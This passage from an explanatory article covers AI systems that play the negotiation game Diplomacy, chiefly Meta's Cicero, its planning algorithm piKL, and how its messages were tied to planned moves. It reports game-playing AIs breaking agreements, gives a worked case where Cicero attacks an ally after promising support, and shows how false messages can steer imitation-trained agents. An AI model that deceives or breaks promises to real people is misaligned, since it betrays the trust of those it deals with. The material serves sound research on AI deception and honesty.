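# Negotiation and betrayal by AI systems that play Diplomacy

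## What is Diplomacy, and why do its players need promises they cannot enforce?

Diplomacy is a strategy board game for seven players that Allan Calhamer designed and first published in 1959. Each player runs one of Europe's great powers in the years before the First World War and tries to take over most of the map. Before every move, the players talk in private and make any deals they like. They then write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. No rule requires them to keep a deal. Computer scientists have written programs for the game since the 1980s, largely because, unlike in chess and poker, players need to negotiate with their opponents and work with some of them as partners.

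### The rules

The powers are Austria-Hungary (Austria for short), England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. The board has 75 provinces, on land and at sea. Of these, 34 are marked as supply centers, each of which supports one military unit, either an army or a fleet. Russia starts with four centers and four units, and every other power starts with three of each, which leaves 12 centers unowned. In Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), the sixth edition of the rulebook, the only element of chance is the draw for countries at the start. All units are equally strong, and two units can never share a province.

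A game year has a spring move and a fall move, each preceded by negotiation. In face-to-face play, the talks last half an hour before the first turn and 15 minutes before later ones. Players may go off to another room, write treaties, spread rumors or try to overhear each other. Each player then writes one order per unit. A unit can hold its place, move to a neighboring province, or support another unit. A fleet at sea can also carry an army across the water. A supporting unit gives up its own move to add its strength to another unit's move or defense. That other unit may belong to a different player, and much of the bargaining is about this kind of support.

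A unit that loses its province to a stronger attack must retreat to a free neighboring province or leave the board. Players count their supply centers in winter, after the fall move. A center changes hands only if a new power's unit occupies it at the end of a fall turn, so a unit that enters in spring and leaves in fall does not capture it. Players with more centers than units may build new units, but only in their own vacant home centers. Players with fewer centers than units must disband the extra units.

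A player who holds 18 of the 34 centers wins. If nobody does, the survivors can agree to a draw, or the game stops at a time or turn limit that the players set beforehand. Of the roughly 156,000 human games collected for *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019), about 40% had a single winner and 60% ended in a draw. When one player pulls ahead, the others often work together to force a draw.

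Players call their messages "press". Full-press Diplomacy allows private messages, while no-press Diplomacy, also called gunboat, forbids all messages. Players of no-press games can still signal through their orders. They can suggest an alliance by supporting another player's unit, and Paquette and colleagues note that they can propose a draw by ordering a convoy to Switzerland, which no unit can enter.

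### One attack, with and without the promised support

In the rulebook's simplest example of support, a French army in Marseilles attacks a German army in Burgundy. If the French army attacks alone, each side has strength 1 and neither army moves. If a second army in neighboring Gascony supports the attack, the attack has strength 2 against 1, so the French army moves into Burgundy and the German army has to retreat.

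In the rulebook's example, both attacking armies are French. Suppose instead that the army in Gascony is English and that England has promised to support the attack. It is fall, and France has left Paris empty because it expects no trouble from England. If England keeps its word, France gets Burgundy and England gets some goodwill. But the English army in Gascony can also reach Paris. If England sends it there, the French attack is back to 1 against 1 and fails, and the English army occupies an undefended supply center. In the winter count, England has gained a center and may build a unit. France has lost a center and has to remove a unit if it had as many units as centers.

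The French player learns of this when everyone reveals their orders, and by then the French orders are fixed too. The rules also forbid discussion before retreats and before winter builds, so the French player cannot complain, or bring Germany in against England, until spring, when England's new unit is already on the board.

Players who want to attack together have to tell each other their orders in advance, because a support order counts only if it names the exact move that the supported unit makes. If an army in Bohemia supports a move from Munich to Silesia, but the army in Munich goes to Tyrolia instead, the support is wasted. Sharing orders also leaves players exposed, because someone who knows a neighbor's orders knows which provinces the neighbor has left open.

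A third party can also make an attack fail. In *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020) describe a case in which France moves from Paris to Burgundy with support from Marseilles, while Germany moves into Burgundy from Munich. France should win 2 to 1. But if Italy attacks Marseilles from Piedmont, the attack cuts the French support, even though it doesn't take Marseilles. That leaves 1 against 1, and neither army gets in. Germany could not have kept France out without Italian help. Anthony and colleagues conclude that players have to form alliances, since the design of the game stops anyone from winning alone. At the start, this follows almost directly from the numbers, because every player has three or four units of equal strength and equal forces block each other. But only one player can reach 18 centers, so a player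 who wants to win outright has to turn on the last partner at some point.

### Zero-sum for seven players, but not for two

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is always matched by others' losses, while in a general-sum game all players can gain or lose together. Standard Diplomacy is zero-sum because the players divide a fixed prize. An outright winner gets all of it, and if nobody wins, a scoring rule splits it among the survivors. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes *sum-of-squares* as one of the two most common such rules. Under this rule, a player's share is the square of their number of supply centers, divided by the sum of everyone's squares.

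That holds for all seven players together, but not for any two of them. Say six players hold five centers each and the seventh holds four. A player with five centers gets 25/166 of the score, about 15.1%. Suppose England and France are allies with five centers each, and each takes one center from Germany, which also has five. Each ally's share rises to 36/172, about 20.9%. Germany's drops to about 5.2%, and the other four players each lose a little.

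This is why players form alliances. In *Challenges in Multi-Player Gaming by Computers*, an account of a 1990s project to program the game, Danny Loeb explains that most alliances are unstable because only one member wins when an alliance gets into a winning position.

Two more terms from game theory make the problem sharper. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. (It deals in probabilities because, when everyone moves at once, a predictable player is easy to take advantage of.) A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, from which no single player can gain by changing only its own. Suppose England and France have promised to help each other take centers from Germany, and suppose for simplicity that each cares only about the centers it gains or loses this turn. Made-up but plausible numbers might be:

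| | France keeps its promise | France breaks its promise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| England keeps its promise | England +1, France +1 | England −1, France +2 |
| England breaks its promise | England +2, France −1 | England 0, France 0 |

England and France face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gains more by breaking its promise, whatever the other does. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore for both to break their promises and end up with nothing, although both would be better off if both kept them.

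An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no change can improve it for one player without making another worse off. Mutual betrayal by England and France is not Pareto-efficient when only those two players are counted. When all seven are counted, every outcome in standard Diplomacy is Pareto-efficient, because the game is zero-sum and any gain for one player lowers another's score, so the criterion is useless for comparing outcomes. It becomes useful in a general-sum variant such as the one in *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), which changes the scoring so that all the players can gain from peace.

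The table leaves out the next turn, which matters a lot. Paquette and colleagues describe each turn as a choice between helping and betraying a player whose help one may need again. Orders become public once revealed, so if a player breaks a promise in 1902, five other possible partners see it. How much this restrains a player depends on how much of the game is left and how badly they need allies.

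Having more than two players also causes problems for the standard methods of game-playing AI. In a balanced two-player zero-sum game, a program that plays a Nash equilibrium strategy will not lose on average, whatever its opponent does. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) point out in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that an equilibrium policy has no such guarantee outside that setting. A Diplomacy player can follow one and still do badly because the other six are not following the same equilibrium.

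Players therefore have to rely on cheap talk, which means messages that anyone can send freely and that bind no one. Cheap talk can still carry information. If England means to support France's attack, it needs to know the exact French move, and France has good reason to tell the truth about it. But an England planning to take Paris would ask the same question and make the same promise. France can't tell from the words alone whether England is sincere, or at least not from words as brief as "I'll support you into Burgundy".

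### Lies, broken promises and betrayals

People who write about Diplomacy often run these three words together, and it pays to keep them apart.

A lie is a message the sender believes is false, or a promise the sender does not intend to keep when making it. In the rulebook's example, Russia tells Germany that the Russian army will leave Prussia, then orders it to stay. Germany believes the promise and orders its army from Berlin to Prussia and its fleet from Kiel to Berlin, but neither unit can move because the Russian army is still in Prussia.

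A broken promise is one that a player does not keep, whatever the player meant when making it. In an example from *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024), Germany agrees with England to move a fleet to Sweden, then sends it to Denmark to defend against France without telling England. Germany may have been sincere when it agreed. A player can also break a promise by writing the wrong order by mistake.

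A player betrays another by attacking or deliberately deserting them after agreeing to cooperate. Germany betrays England, for example, if it agrees to move to Sweden with English support but attacks the English unit in Norway instead. The English march into Paris is also a betrayal.

A single act can be a lie, a broken promise and a betrayal, but it need not be all three. A player who invents a rumor about Turkey's plans has lied without breaking a promise. So has a player who makes a promise in bad faith but then finds it convenient to keep. A player who sincerely makes an alliance in the spring and changes their mind by the fall can betray the ally without having lied.

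Broken promises and lies also require different evidence. Anyone with the messages and the orders can check for broken promises. Wongkamjan and colleagues count one whenever a player's final orders leave out an action that the player committed to. A lie depends on what the sender meant at the time, which the board doesn't show. Wongkamjan and colleagues use "deception" more broadly than "lying", to include changes of plan that a player fails to mention, so a count of deceptions in their sense is not a count of lies.

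### Programs that play Diplomacy

*Evaluation of Suggestions during Automated Negotiations* (Kraus, Ephrati and Lehmann, 1989) describes Diplomat, which Loeb considered the first serious attempt at a Diplomacy program. Three programmers built it over three years at the Hebrew University. It negotiated by exchanging declarations, questions, suggestions and answers in a formal language. As England, for instance, it could propose a cooperation agreement with France against Germany. To evaluate a detailed suggestion, it worked out a plan that fitted the suggestion and compared the plan's expected profit with that of other plans. It also estimated how loyal the other players were and had an adjustable loyalty setting of its own. Kraus and colleagues examined 63 agreements that Diplomat had signed and report that it correctly predicted whether the ally meant to keep the agreement in 92% of cases.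 Diplomat also broke agreements much as people do, and many of its human opponents failed to guess which player was the machine.

Loeb's project started with strategy and left negotiation for later, but its message language remained in use long afterward. In 2002 hobbyist programmers adapted it for the Diplomacy AI Development Environment, or DAIDE, a common platform on which anybody's program could play anybody else's. David Norman's *The Diplomacy AI Development Environment (DAIDE) Project* describes the language's levels. Level 0 allowed no messages, level 10 allowed offers of peace and alliance, level 20 allowed talk about specific moves, and level 130 allowed nearly anything a player could say in plain English. The early programs were much less impressive than the language, and the best of them, DumbBot, took 15 hours to write. DumbBot did once win outright against human players in a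 four-player variant, apparently because each of them had decided to deal with the other humans first.

Researchers began using neural networks for no-press Diplomacy in 2019. Searching through the possible moves, as chess programs do, was impractical because each turn has between 10^21 and 10^64 legal combinations of orders, by Anthony and colleagues' estimate, compared with fewer than 100 legal moves in chess. Paquette and colleagues trained a neural network, DipNet, to imitate the orders in their collection of human games, and it easily beat the older rule-based programs. In *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) added a search one step ahead to a network of this kind and reached the top 2% of human players on a popular website. Meta's Diplodocus followed in 2022. An expert player whose observations appear in *AI Finds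 A Way* (2026) said it often gave up areas that people would think vital and pushed into ones that were easier to defend.

None of these networks could talk to other players. Cicero, which Meta also presented in 2022, combined a language model with a planning system and played the full-press game in ordinary English. Bakhtin and colleagues entered it in 40 games of an anonymous online league, where it scored more than double the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) later showed that general-purpose language models could play full-press games without specialized training.

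## How did Cicero predict other players and choose its moves?

On every turn, Cicero predicts what the other six players will do, then picks the orders that should score best against that prediction. It bases its messages on the same plans. Predicting people is the hard part. By 2021, Meta's researchers could train a strong Diplomacy program without any human examples, but it cooperated poorly with humans.

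### Why self-play was not enough

In self-play, a system plays against copies of itself and learns from the results. Programs for chess, Go and two-player poker became superhuman this way. With enough computing power, suitable self-play algorithms find an equilibrium policy for two-player zero-sum games like these, and a program that follows such a policy doesn't need any information about its opponent.

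A Diplomacy program needs to know something about how its allies play. Suppose two allies each have a unit next to an enemy province, and one unit has to attack while the other supports it. Either "the northern unit attacks" or "the southern unit attacks" works as a convention, as long as both players follow the same one. If they don't, either both units attack and block each other, or both support a move that nobody makes. Self-play will settle on some convention, but not necessarily the one that humans use. Language is the extreme case, because nothing would lead a system that talked only to copies of itself to use English.

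Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues showed in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) that this happens in practice. Their program, DORA, learned no-press Diplomacy entirely from self-play. In a two-player version, France against Austria, it averaged 78% of the score against top human players, after a statistical correction for luck. In the seven-player game, however, one DORA scored only 11% against six copies of SearchBot, a program by Gray and colleagues that had learned from human games. An equal player would get one seventh, or 14.3%. One SearchBot among six DORAs scored just 1.1%, so how well DORA did in the seven-player game depended on whether most of the other players were copies of itself.

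DORA did poorly even against another version of itself. The researchers trained a second DORA with the same method but a different random seed, and each version scored only 3% to 8% at a table with six copies of the other.

A year later, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* described a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, in which every game had one program and six people. DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd of the 43 participants with at least five games. Diplodocus-High, one of two versions of Diplodocus, was also trained by self-play, but with a penalty for straying from human play. It averaged 27% and ranked first. Each average has a standard error of 3 or 4 points, so the order at the very top is uncertain, but luck is unlikely to explain the 14-point gap between the two programs. Three expert players reviewed the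 games without knowing which program was which, and each named a version of Diplodocus as the program they would most like to cooperate with.

The same problem occurs in other games and tasks, including Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), a policy trained to imitate human play scored about 19 with simulated human partners. A policy that started from human play, but then trained by self-play with no penalty for deviating from human play, scored about 7.

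Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, found something similar in simulated driving, and they credit the Diplomacy work for the idea. Their self-play drivers caused collisions in 2.1% of runs among recorded human traffic. A penalty for straying from just 30 minutes of human driving cut that to 0.7%. (The recorded cars could not react, so this was a test of fitting in with people, not of bargaining with them.)

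Six-player poker is one exception. Self-play without human data was enough to reach superhuman performance, and Bakhtin and colleagues suggest in the Cicero paper that this may be because poker players have few chances to cooperate.

### Copying people, and why it is brittle

If self-play does not teach a program how humans play, an alternative is to learn from human games. Meta obtained 125,261 games from webDiplomacy.net. Of these, 40,408 included dialogue, with 12,901,662 messages in total.

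Behavioral cloning means training a network to predict what a human player did next in recorded games. The input to Cicero's version includes the board, the recent orders, a rating of the player's skill, and the messages that player has sent and received. It leaves out conversations between other players because a real player could not read them. The network outputs probabilities for everyone's orders.

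A clone of this kind predicts people well, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that it tends to play worse than the people it copies. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a chess network trained on the games of players rated around 1900, which was clearly weaker than those players in all but the fastest games. People at that level plan ahead, and a network that only copies their moves fails to reproduce some of that planning.

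The clone's other weakness is that a false message can change its predictions, which matters more in a game where players often lie. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which Cicero plays England. The clone first assigns about 94% probability to England convoying an army to Norway, a natural follow-up to its opening. Then Russia, which would much rather see that army in Belgium, thanks England for agreeing to send it there, although England never agreed. After that message, the clone assigns 85% to Belgium.

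The researchers attribute this to the clone treating an effect as a cause. In human games, people usually write "thanks for agreeing" after somebody has agreed, so in the data the message is good evidence of an agreement, but it doesn't create one. Any opponent who noticed this could steer a pure clone by thanking it for agreements it never made.

Simulated games suggest that clones are easy to manipulate in general. One Cicero playing against six clones scored 32%, and it scored 50% with a setting that made it send about four times as many messages. In human games, players who exchange many friendly messages tend to be friendly to each other, and the clones had learned that pattern. Against six ordinary Ciceros, it scored 15.7% with the setting and 14.3% without it, a difference within the margin of error.

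### piKL: leaving human play at a price

Cicero combines the two approaches with piKL, an algorithm that Jacob and colleagues introduced. It assumes that every player wants a high score but also tends to play as humans usually do. For a player with policy π, the quantity to maximize is

U(π) = u(π) − λ · KL(π ‖ τ)

Here u(π) is the expected score, given what the others do, and τ is the anchor policy, which in Cicero is the behavioral clone. The last term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

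KL(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) · ln(π(a) / τ(a)), summed over all actions a

The KL divergence is zero when π and τ are identical, and it grows as π puts more weight on actions that τ treats as rare. λ sets the size of the penalty for departing from τ. A very large λ makes π match the cloned policy τ, while a λ near zero makes π purely maximize score.

Suppose the other players' policies are fixed, and let Q(a) be the expected score of action a against them. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one action to another cannot help. This means that Q(a) − λ · ln(π(a)/τ(a)) has to be the same for every action, and solving for π gives

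π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ)

Cicero multiplies the probability that the clone gives each action by a factor that rises steeply with the action's value, then rescales the results so that they sum to one.

The other players' policies are not fixed, since they depend on what everyone else is likely to do, so piKL works in repeated rounds. In each round, it calculates Q for every player against the others' average policies so far, applies the formula, and mixes the result into the running average (in round t, the new policy gets weight 1/t). The averages approach an equilibrium of the modified game, in which nobody can gain by changing policy once the penalty for leaving the anchor is included. This is weaker than a Nash equilibrium of Diplomacy itself. Jacob and colleagues' proof that piKL comes close to a Nash equilibrium covers only two-player zero-sum games.

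They also tested piKL in no-press Diplomacy. With λ at 0.1, it predicted human orders about as well as the clone did and scored 1.4 times as much as the clone. With λ at 0.001, it slightly outscored a search with no anchor and also predicted human orders better. So a slight pull toward human play didn't make the program weaker, at least against opponents that had themselves learned from human games. DORA predicted only 29% of human orders. A related program that began self-play from a human clone predicted 38%, which suggests that self-play soon drifts away from human play even when it starts there.

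Cicero uses a variant called DiL-piKL, for "distributional lambda", which draws λ at random in each round instead of fixing it. One can think of each λ as a type of player. The higher the λ, the more the player does what people in their position usually do rather than what they calculate to be best. Cicero doesn't know which type it is facing, so it plans for a mixture of six values, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.001 to 0.3. It also raises or lowers all six depending on how uncertain the position is, because the researchers had noticed informally that people react less to a given difference in value when there is more uncertainty.

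Later programs have kept using piKL. In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained a general-purpose language model to reproduce policies that piKL had computed. In no-press games among five programs, the model scored 23.0% and the part of Cicero that chooses moves scored 20.8%, both without search. Xu and colleagues estimated from the number of processors each project used that the model's training data was 1.5% the size of Cicero's.

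### A worked example

In this example, the numbers are invented and the other players' policies stay fixed. An ally has promised to support Cicero's attack. Given the conversation, the clone assigns a probability of 0.9 to the ally giving the support and 0.1 to the ally attacking Cicero instead. Supporting is worth 0.30 to the ally, and attacking is worth 0.36.

These values are expected shares of the final score. According to Brown and colleagues, the maximum is 1.0 and the average player gets 1/7, or about 0.143. So this ally is doing well and could do somewhat better by betraying Cicero.

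With two actions, it is easiest to work with odds. The odds of an attack are the clone's odds times exp(difference in value / λ):

- With λ = 0.1, the odds are (0.1/0.9) × exp(0.06/0.1) ≈ 0.20. The prediction is about 83% support.
- With λ = 0.01, the odds are (0.1/0.9) × exp(0.06/0.01) ≈ 45. The prediction is about 2% support.

The promise and the incentive are the same in both cases, which differ only in λ, how strongly the ally is assumed to follow human habit. Nobody knows the right λ, which is a good reason to use several. Across Cicero's six values, before any adjustment for uncertainty, the predicted chance of support ranges from almost zero to 88% and averages about 38%. A cautious player with that forecast might still try the attack, but would probably not leave a home center empty while doing it.

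### From private messages to a forecast for six players

Messages affect Cicero's forecast only through the anchor. When a new message arrives, the clone's probabilities change, and piKL starts from the new ones.

There are far too many legal combinations of orders to consider each one, so Cicero first narrows them down to 35 per player. Some come from the clone, and others from a policy trained by self-play, which can suggest strong moves that humans rarely find.

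Cicero's forecasts also have to account for which players have seen which messages. If Cicero, playing Italy, has discussed a move to Venice with Austria, the forecast should not have France react to it, since France never saw the messages. Running piKL on all seven players at once would get this wrong, so Cicero plans pair by pair. For each of the other six players, it runs 256 rounds of DiL-piKL between itself and that player, with an anchor based on the conversation between the two. In each round, the self-play policy fills in orders for the remaining five players.

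This produces six separate forecasts, but Cicero can't combine them as if they were independent, because other players make deals it cannot see. Suppose France is equally likely to move to Ruhr or Munich, and Germany has secretly agreed to support whichever move France makes. Combining independent forecasts would pair France's move with the wrong German support half the time.

Cicero corrects for this by sampling 1,000 combinations of orders from the separate forecasts and weighting each one. The weight is the combination's probability under the self-play policy, which has learned how players' orders tend to fit together, divided by the product of the probabilities of each player's orders taken separately. In the example, a matching pair of orders has a joint probability of 0.5, and the product of the separate probabilities is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the pair gets a weight of 2. A mismatched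 pair gets a weight of 0. The forecast therefore reflects the likely effect of the deal between France and Germany, even though the deal stays secret.

### What a position is worth

All of this needs a value function, a network that estimates each player's final score from a position. Human games alone were not enough to train a good one, because Meta had only about 100,000 final results, and a game's result is a very noisy measure of how good a position was halfway through. Self-play can supply as many games as the computers can run, but without restraints it can produce strategies that fit poorly with how humans play, as happened with DORA.

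Meta's solution was to use piKL in self-play, so that every simulated player was penalized for departing from human habits. Simulating the conversations as well would have taken far too much computation. But the orders in human games already reflect the players' deals. When two people have agreed on a supported attack, for example, their orders match. The researchers therefore used one anchor for all seven players together, rather than one for each, so combinations of orders that fit together kept their higher probability even without simulated dialogue. They called this version CoShar piKL, for "correlated and shared", and trained Cicero with an approximation that required less computation.

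The shared anchor seems to have helped when players coordinated, which is the setting it was meant for. Brown and colleagues tested several value functions in a program playing against six agents that coordinated their orders. The program scored 55% with the value function from Cicero's training, 47% with one trained using separate anchors, and 45% to 46% with those learned by imitation. When the programs did not coordinate, Cicero's value function scored 22%, compared with 26% for the one trained using separate anchors, which makes sense because its estimates assume that other players will make deals. In games against six clones, Cicero's score fell from 32% to 26% when its value function was replaced with one learned only from human games.

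The value function takes in the board and recent orders but no messages. Its estimates can reflect that attacking a neighbor tends to lead to a long war, since that shows on the board, but not whether the attack also broke a promise. Similarly, Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero considered dialogue only in terms of the current turn's actions and did not model how its messages would affect a relationship over the rest of the game.

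### Choosing Cicero's own orders

Once Cicero has a forecast for the other six players, it chooses the action with the highest value of

u(a) + λ · ln τ(a), with λ = 0.003

Here u(a) is the action's expected score against the forecast, and τ(a) is the probability that a human in Cicero's seat would play it after the same conversation. This rule picks the single best action, whereas piKL's predictions for other players spread probability over many actions. The rule's λ is also near the bottom of the range that Cicero uses for other players. Cicero therefore models the others as fairly human but gives expected score more weight when choosing its own moves, as Diplodocus did.

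If Cicero is instead the one that has promised support, supporting comes to 0.30 + 0.003 × ln 0.9, or about 0.2997, and attacking comes to 0.36 + 0.003 × ln 0.1, or about 0.3531, so Cicero attacks. With these probabilities, Cicero drops the action that fits its dialogue once another action is worth about 0.007 more (0.003 × ln 9).

That is small compared with the average player's score of 0.143. On the earlier board with six five-center players, capturing a center from another of the six raises a player's sum-of-squares share by about 0.064, so 0.007 is roughly a tenth of the gain from capturing one center. Even if the clone assigned the attack a probability of only one in a thousand, the threshold would rise to just 0.02.

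According to Brown and colleagues, the small λ made Cicero prefer actions consistent with its dialogue when several actions had similar predicted values. We can't tell from this alone how often Cicero broke promises, because it also wrote its messages to fit its current plan, so the move it promised was often already the best one.

### Doubting people without a lie detector

Cicero estimates what another player will probably do from both the conversation and that player's incentives, without separately judging whether a message is a lie. The anchor accounts for the conversation. It comes from real games, in which people often break their word, so it may give even a firm promise less than a 100% chance of being kept. The values account for the incentives, so the more a player would lose by keeping a promise, the less weight Cicero gives it.

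The same mechanism protects Cicero from messages like Russia's false thanks. Suppose the clone puts 85% on Belgium and 15% on Norway. Under the final rule, Cicero chooses Norway if it is worth only about 0.005 more than Belgium. Brown and colleagues write that planning "eliminates this weakness". That is a strong claim, but it is consistent with the simulated games, in which extra talk gained almost nothing against Cicero.

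Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate the approach with one position. Cicero is playing France and is stuck in a fight with England that both would be better off ending. It has just offered a truce so that England can attack Russia and France can attack Italy. The researchers then try three replies from England.

In the first, England agrees to leave the English Channel if France, played by Cicero, moves its fleet back to the North Atlantic. Cicero gives an 85% probability that England will withdraw to the North Sea. It pulls its fleet back as agreed and starts moving its armies away from the coast.

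In the second case, England refuses, saying that France has been fighting it all game and can't be trusted. Cicero now predicts about a 90% chance that England will attack. It keeps its armies on the coast and sends the fleet to attack Edinburgh.

In the third reply, England again says yes, but only if France also moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland. Cicero's planning rules this out because leaving both places would make France too vulnerable. Cicero still pulls the fleet back, but keeps its armies on the coast to defend. It chooses these moves without deciding whether England is lying. A behavior-cloned model that took friendly messages at face value might have agreed to move the armies too.

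The researchers chose this position to illustrate the mechanism, so it doesn't show how often such forecasts came true. The method is weak when England would do equally well by withdrawing or attacking, because the values then cancel out of the formula and the prediction is simply the anchor's. In that case, an English player who planned to attack but wrote what honest players usually write would be believed about as often as honest players are.

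## How did Cicero turn its plans into messages?

Every message Cicero sent began as a set of moves. Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate the process with a short exchange between England, played by Cicero, and France. England suggests that both players send a fleet to the English Channel, so that the fleets block each other from entering. France refuses because it needs its fleet in the Mid-Atlantic to guard against Italy. Cicero's planner then chooses a new pair of moves, in which the English fleet in London goes to the North Sea and the French fleet in Brest goes to the Mid-Atlantic. A language model takes these moves and the conversation so far as input, and writes that England will move to the North Sea instead.

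A message's *intent* is the set of moves planned for the two players. The language model that puts intents into words has 2.7 billion parameters, which was not large even in 2022. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* compares it with GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion. Cicero's language model writes several candidate messages, filters discard some of them, and Cicero sends one of the rest. Cicero computes a new intent whenever it sends or receives a message, and when the turn ends, it plays its own moves from the latest one.

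With this division of labor, the language model needs little strategic ability and doesn't even have to work out which moves are legal. Noam Brown, one of Cicero's developers, said in Popular Science's *Meta’s new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world* that the more strategy the team could take away from the language model, the better it did.

Cicero's league games allowed only five minutes of negotiation per turn, and writing one message took 10 to 30 seconds, so the team had a separate machine handle the conversation with each player. Only a new message from that player could interrupt it. Bakhtin and colleagues note in their supplementary materials that a message to England could therefore miss what Germany had just written.

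Another model decided whether to write to a player. It imitated human habits, but the top 5% of players send almost 2.5 times as many messages per turn as the average player. The team therefore added rules to make Cicero send more messages. In the first two years of a game, it tried to write to everyone at the start of each turn. After that, it tried to write to any player if its plan involved supporting or convoying that player's units, joining that player in an attack, or receiving support or a convoy from that player.

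### Labeling messages with the moves they imply

To train a model to express intents, Meta needed examples of messages paired with intents. Records of human games contain the messages and the final orders, but not what the players had in mind when they wrote.

Training the model with players' final orders as the intent behind their messages could teach it to lie. In the earlier case, England promises to support the French attack on Burgundy, then marches into Paris. The training example would pair a plan to take Paris with a promise of support. With enough examples like this, the model would learn to promise help to players it planned to attack. Final orders can also differ from what honest players wrote, because they may change their plans later in the turn.

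The researchers labeled each message with the moves it implied. They defined a message's intent as the moves its sender and recipient would most likely make, this turn and over the next few, if neither wrote anything more. A separate "intent model" estimated these moves from the board and the conversation.

They trained the intent model only on turns in which the players' orders seemed to match their words. Nobody could check millions of messages by hand, so they used a dialogue model as a rough lie detector. After a broken promise, the victim often complains. For each turn, the researchers computed how probable it was, according to the dialogue model, that one player would begin the next turn by sending another a message like "you lied to me last turn". The score was

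L = max over pairs (i, j) of Σ P(i sends m to j), summed over a list of such complaints m

where P takes into account the turn's messages and the position that followed. The researchers removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores and called the rest "truthful".

This method detects broken promises rather than lies, and it may miss broken promises that the victim would not notice. But broken promises are the right basis for labeling messages, because the labels should reflect whether a player's orders match what the player said.

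When the intent model labeled a message, it received the conversation only up to that point, so later changes of plan could not affect the label. The researchers also added two invented messages in which the players told each other "I've entered those orders," so the model predicted moves as if the talks had just ended in agreement. To predict the recipient's moves, the model received only the recipient's conversation with the sender, as if the recipient were coordinating with nobody else.

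To test the labels, the researchers wrote down by hand the orders mentioned in 194 messages. A simple version of the intent model predicted those orders 77% of the time. Starting from a model that had already learned Diplomacy dialogue raised this to 87%, adding the invented agreement raised it to 93%, and using the truthful subset raised it to 97%. Most of the gain therefore came before the researchers removed any suspected lies. The test was fairly lenient, since a prediction counted as correct if it included the orders in the message, regardless of what it predicted for other units.

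The language model that writes Cicero's messages still trained on human players' lies. Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not to Lie* describes these lies as a challenge for the team, but the labels make them much less harmful. England's false promise now appears next to a plan to support France, so the model learns from it how to promise support when Cicero plans to give it.

### Choosing the intent during a game

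During a game, the planner supplies the intent. Cicero's half of the intent is the move that Cicero currently plans to make. Bakhtin and colleagues write that this choice maximizes Cicero's honesty and its ability to coordinate.

The recipient's half is partly a prediction and partly a proposal. Cicero first shortlists moves that are at least a tenth as probable as the top move, both in the planner's forecast of the recipient's move and in a model of what humans would discuss at that point. It then picks the one that is best for itself.

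Suppose Cicero plays France and plans to attack Burgundy from Marseilles, and England has an army in Gascony. With invented numbers, the choice might look like this:

| The English army | Planner's forecast | Chance that people would discuss it | Value to Cicero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| holds | 50% | 30% | 0.17 |
| supports the attack | 32% | 60% | 0.20 |
| attacks Paris | 15% | 1% | 0.11 |
| leaves for Spain | 3% | 9% | 0.22 |

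The English army leaving for Spain would be best for Cicero, but the forecast probability of that move is 3%, below the cutoff of 5%. The attack on Paris fails the other test, because players seldom discuss an attack with its victim. Of the two moves left, support is worth more, so Cicero requests it even though it forecasts that England will probably hold. Meta AI (2022) gives an example of a message that such an intent could produce, in which France politely asks whether England is willing to support it into Burgundy this turn.

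The forecast gives more weight to moves that benefit the recipient, so Cicero can't simply propose the moves that would help it most, and its proposals will often benefit both sides.

The designers named two risks of using Cicero's real plan. Cicero might reveal too much, for example by telling a player which of their territories it was about to attack. Hostile intents might also confuse the language model. The labels describe what messages imply, so an attack on the recipient would usually appear as an intent only if a human had announced it to the victim. People rarely do that, so the model had few examples of what to write to someone it was about to attack.

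The team also considered richer intents, which could specify a message's tone, third parties' moves, or which planned moves to discuss. They rejected the idea because such intents would be harder to label and plan with, and more likely to give the language model unfamiliar input.

### Did the intents improve the messages?

Two expert players rated unfiltered messages from three versions of the model in 126 game situations. A message counted as high quality if it was notably better than what an average human would write.

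| What the model saw | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | High quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| Conversation and board | 84% | 83% | 29% |
| Conversation, board and intent | 87% | 93% | 37% |

Adding the intent made 12 more of the 126 messages consistent with the plan, but only 4 more consistent with the board. Most of the improvement in describing the board came from showing it to the model. The raters didn't know which version had written which message, but they were members of the research team. They had also picked situations they found interesting, so the percentages may not be typical of a whole game.

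It is less clear how much the intents helped Cicero win. In a Reddit question-and-answer session, the team, posting as MetaAI_Official, said they had not tried a version without intents against people. They expected it to frustrate the other players and to be easy to spot as an AI. In simulated games against six clones, Cicero scored slightly higher with intents and filters switched off, at 35.5% compared with 32.0%. This is weak evidence, since switching off the filters let Cicero send more messages, which was enough to win clones over. Against six ordinary Ciceros, switching them off made no measurable difference.

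### Throwing out bad messages

Cicero sent about 130 messages per game, and it could lose an ally by sending a single nonsensical one. In one test game, Cicero, playing Austria, asked Italy to move a unit to Venice, then said it didn't like the move. Italy, played by one of the researchers, pointed out that Cicero had suggested it.

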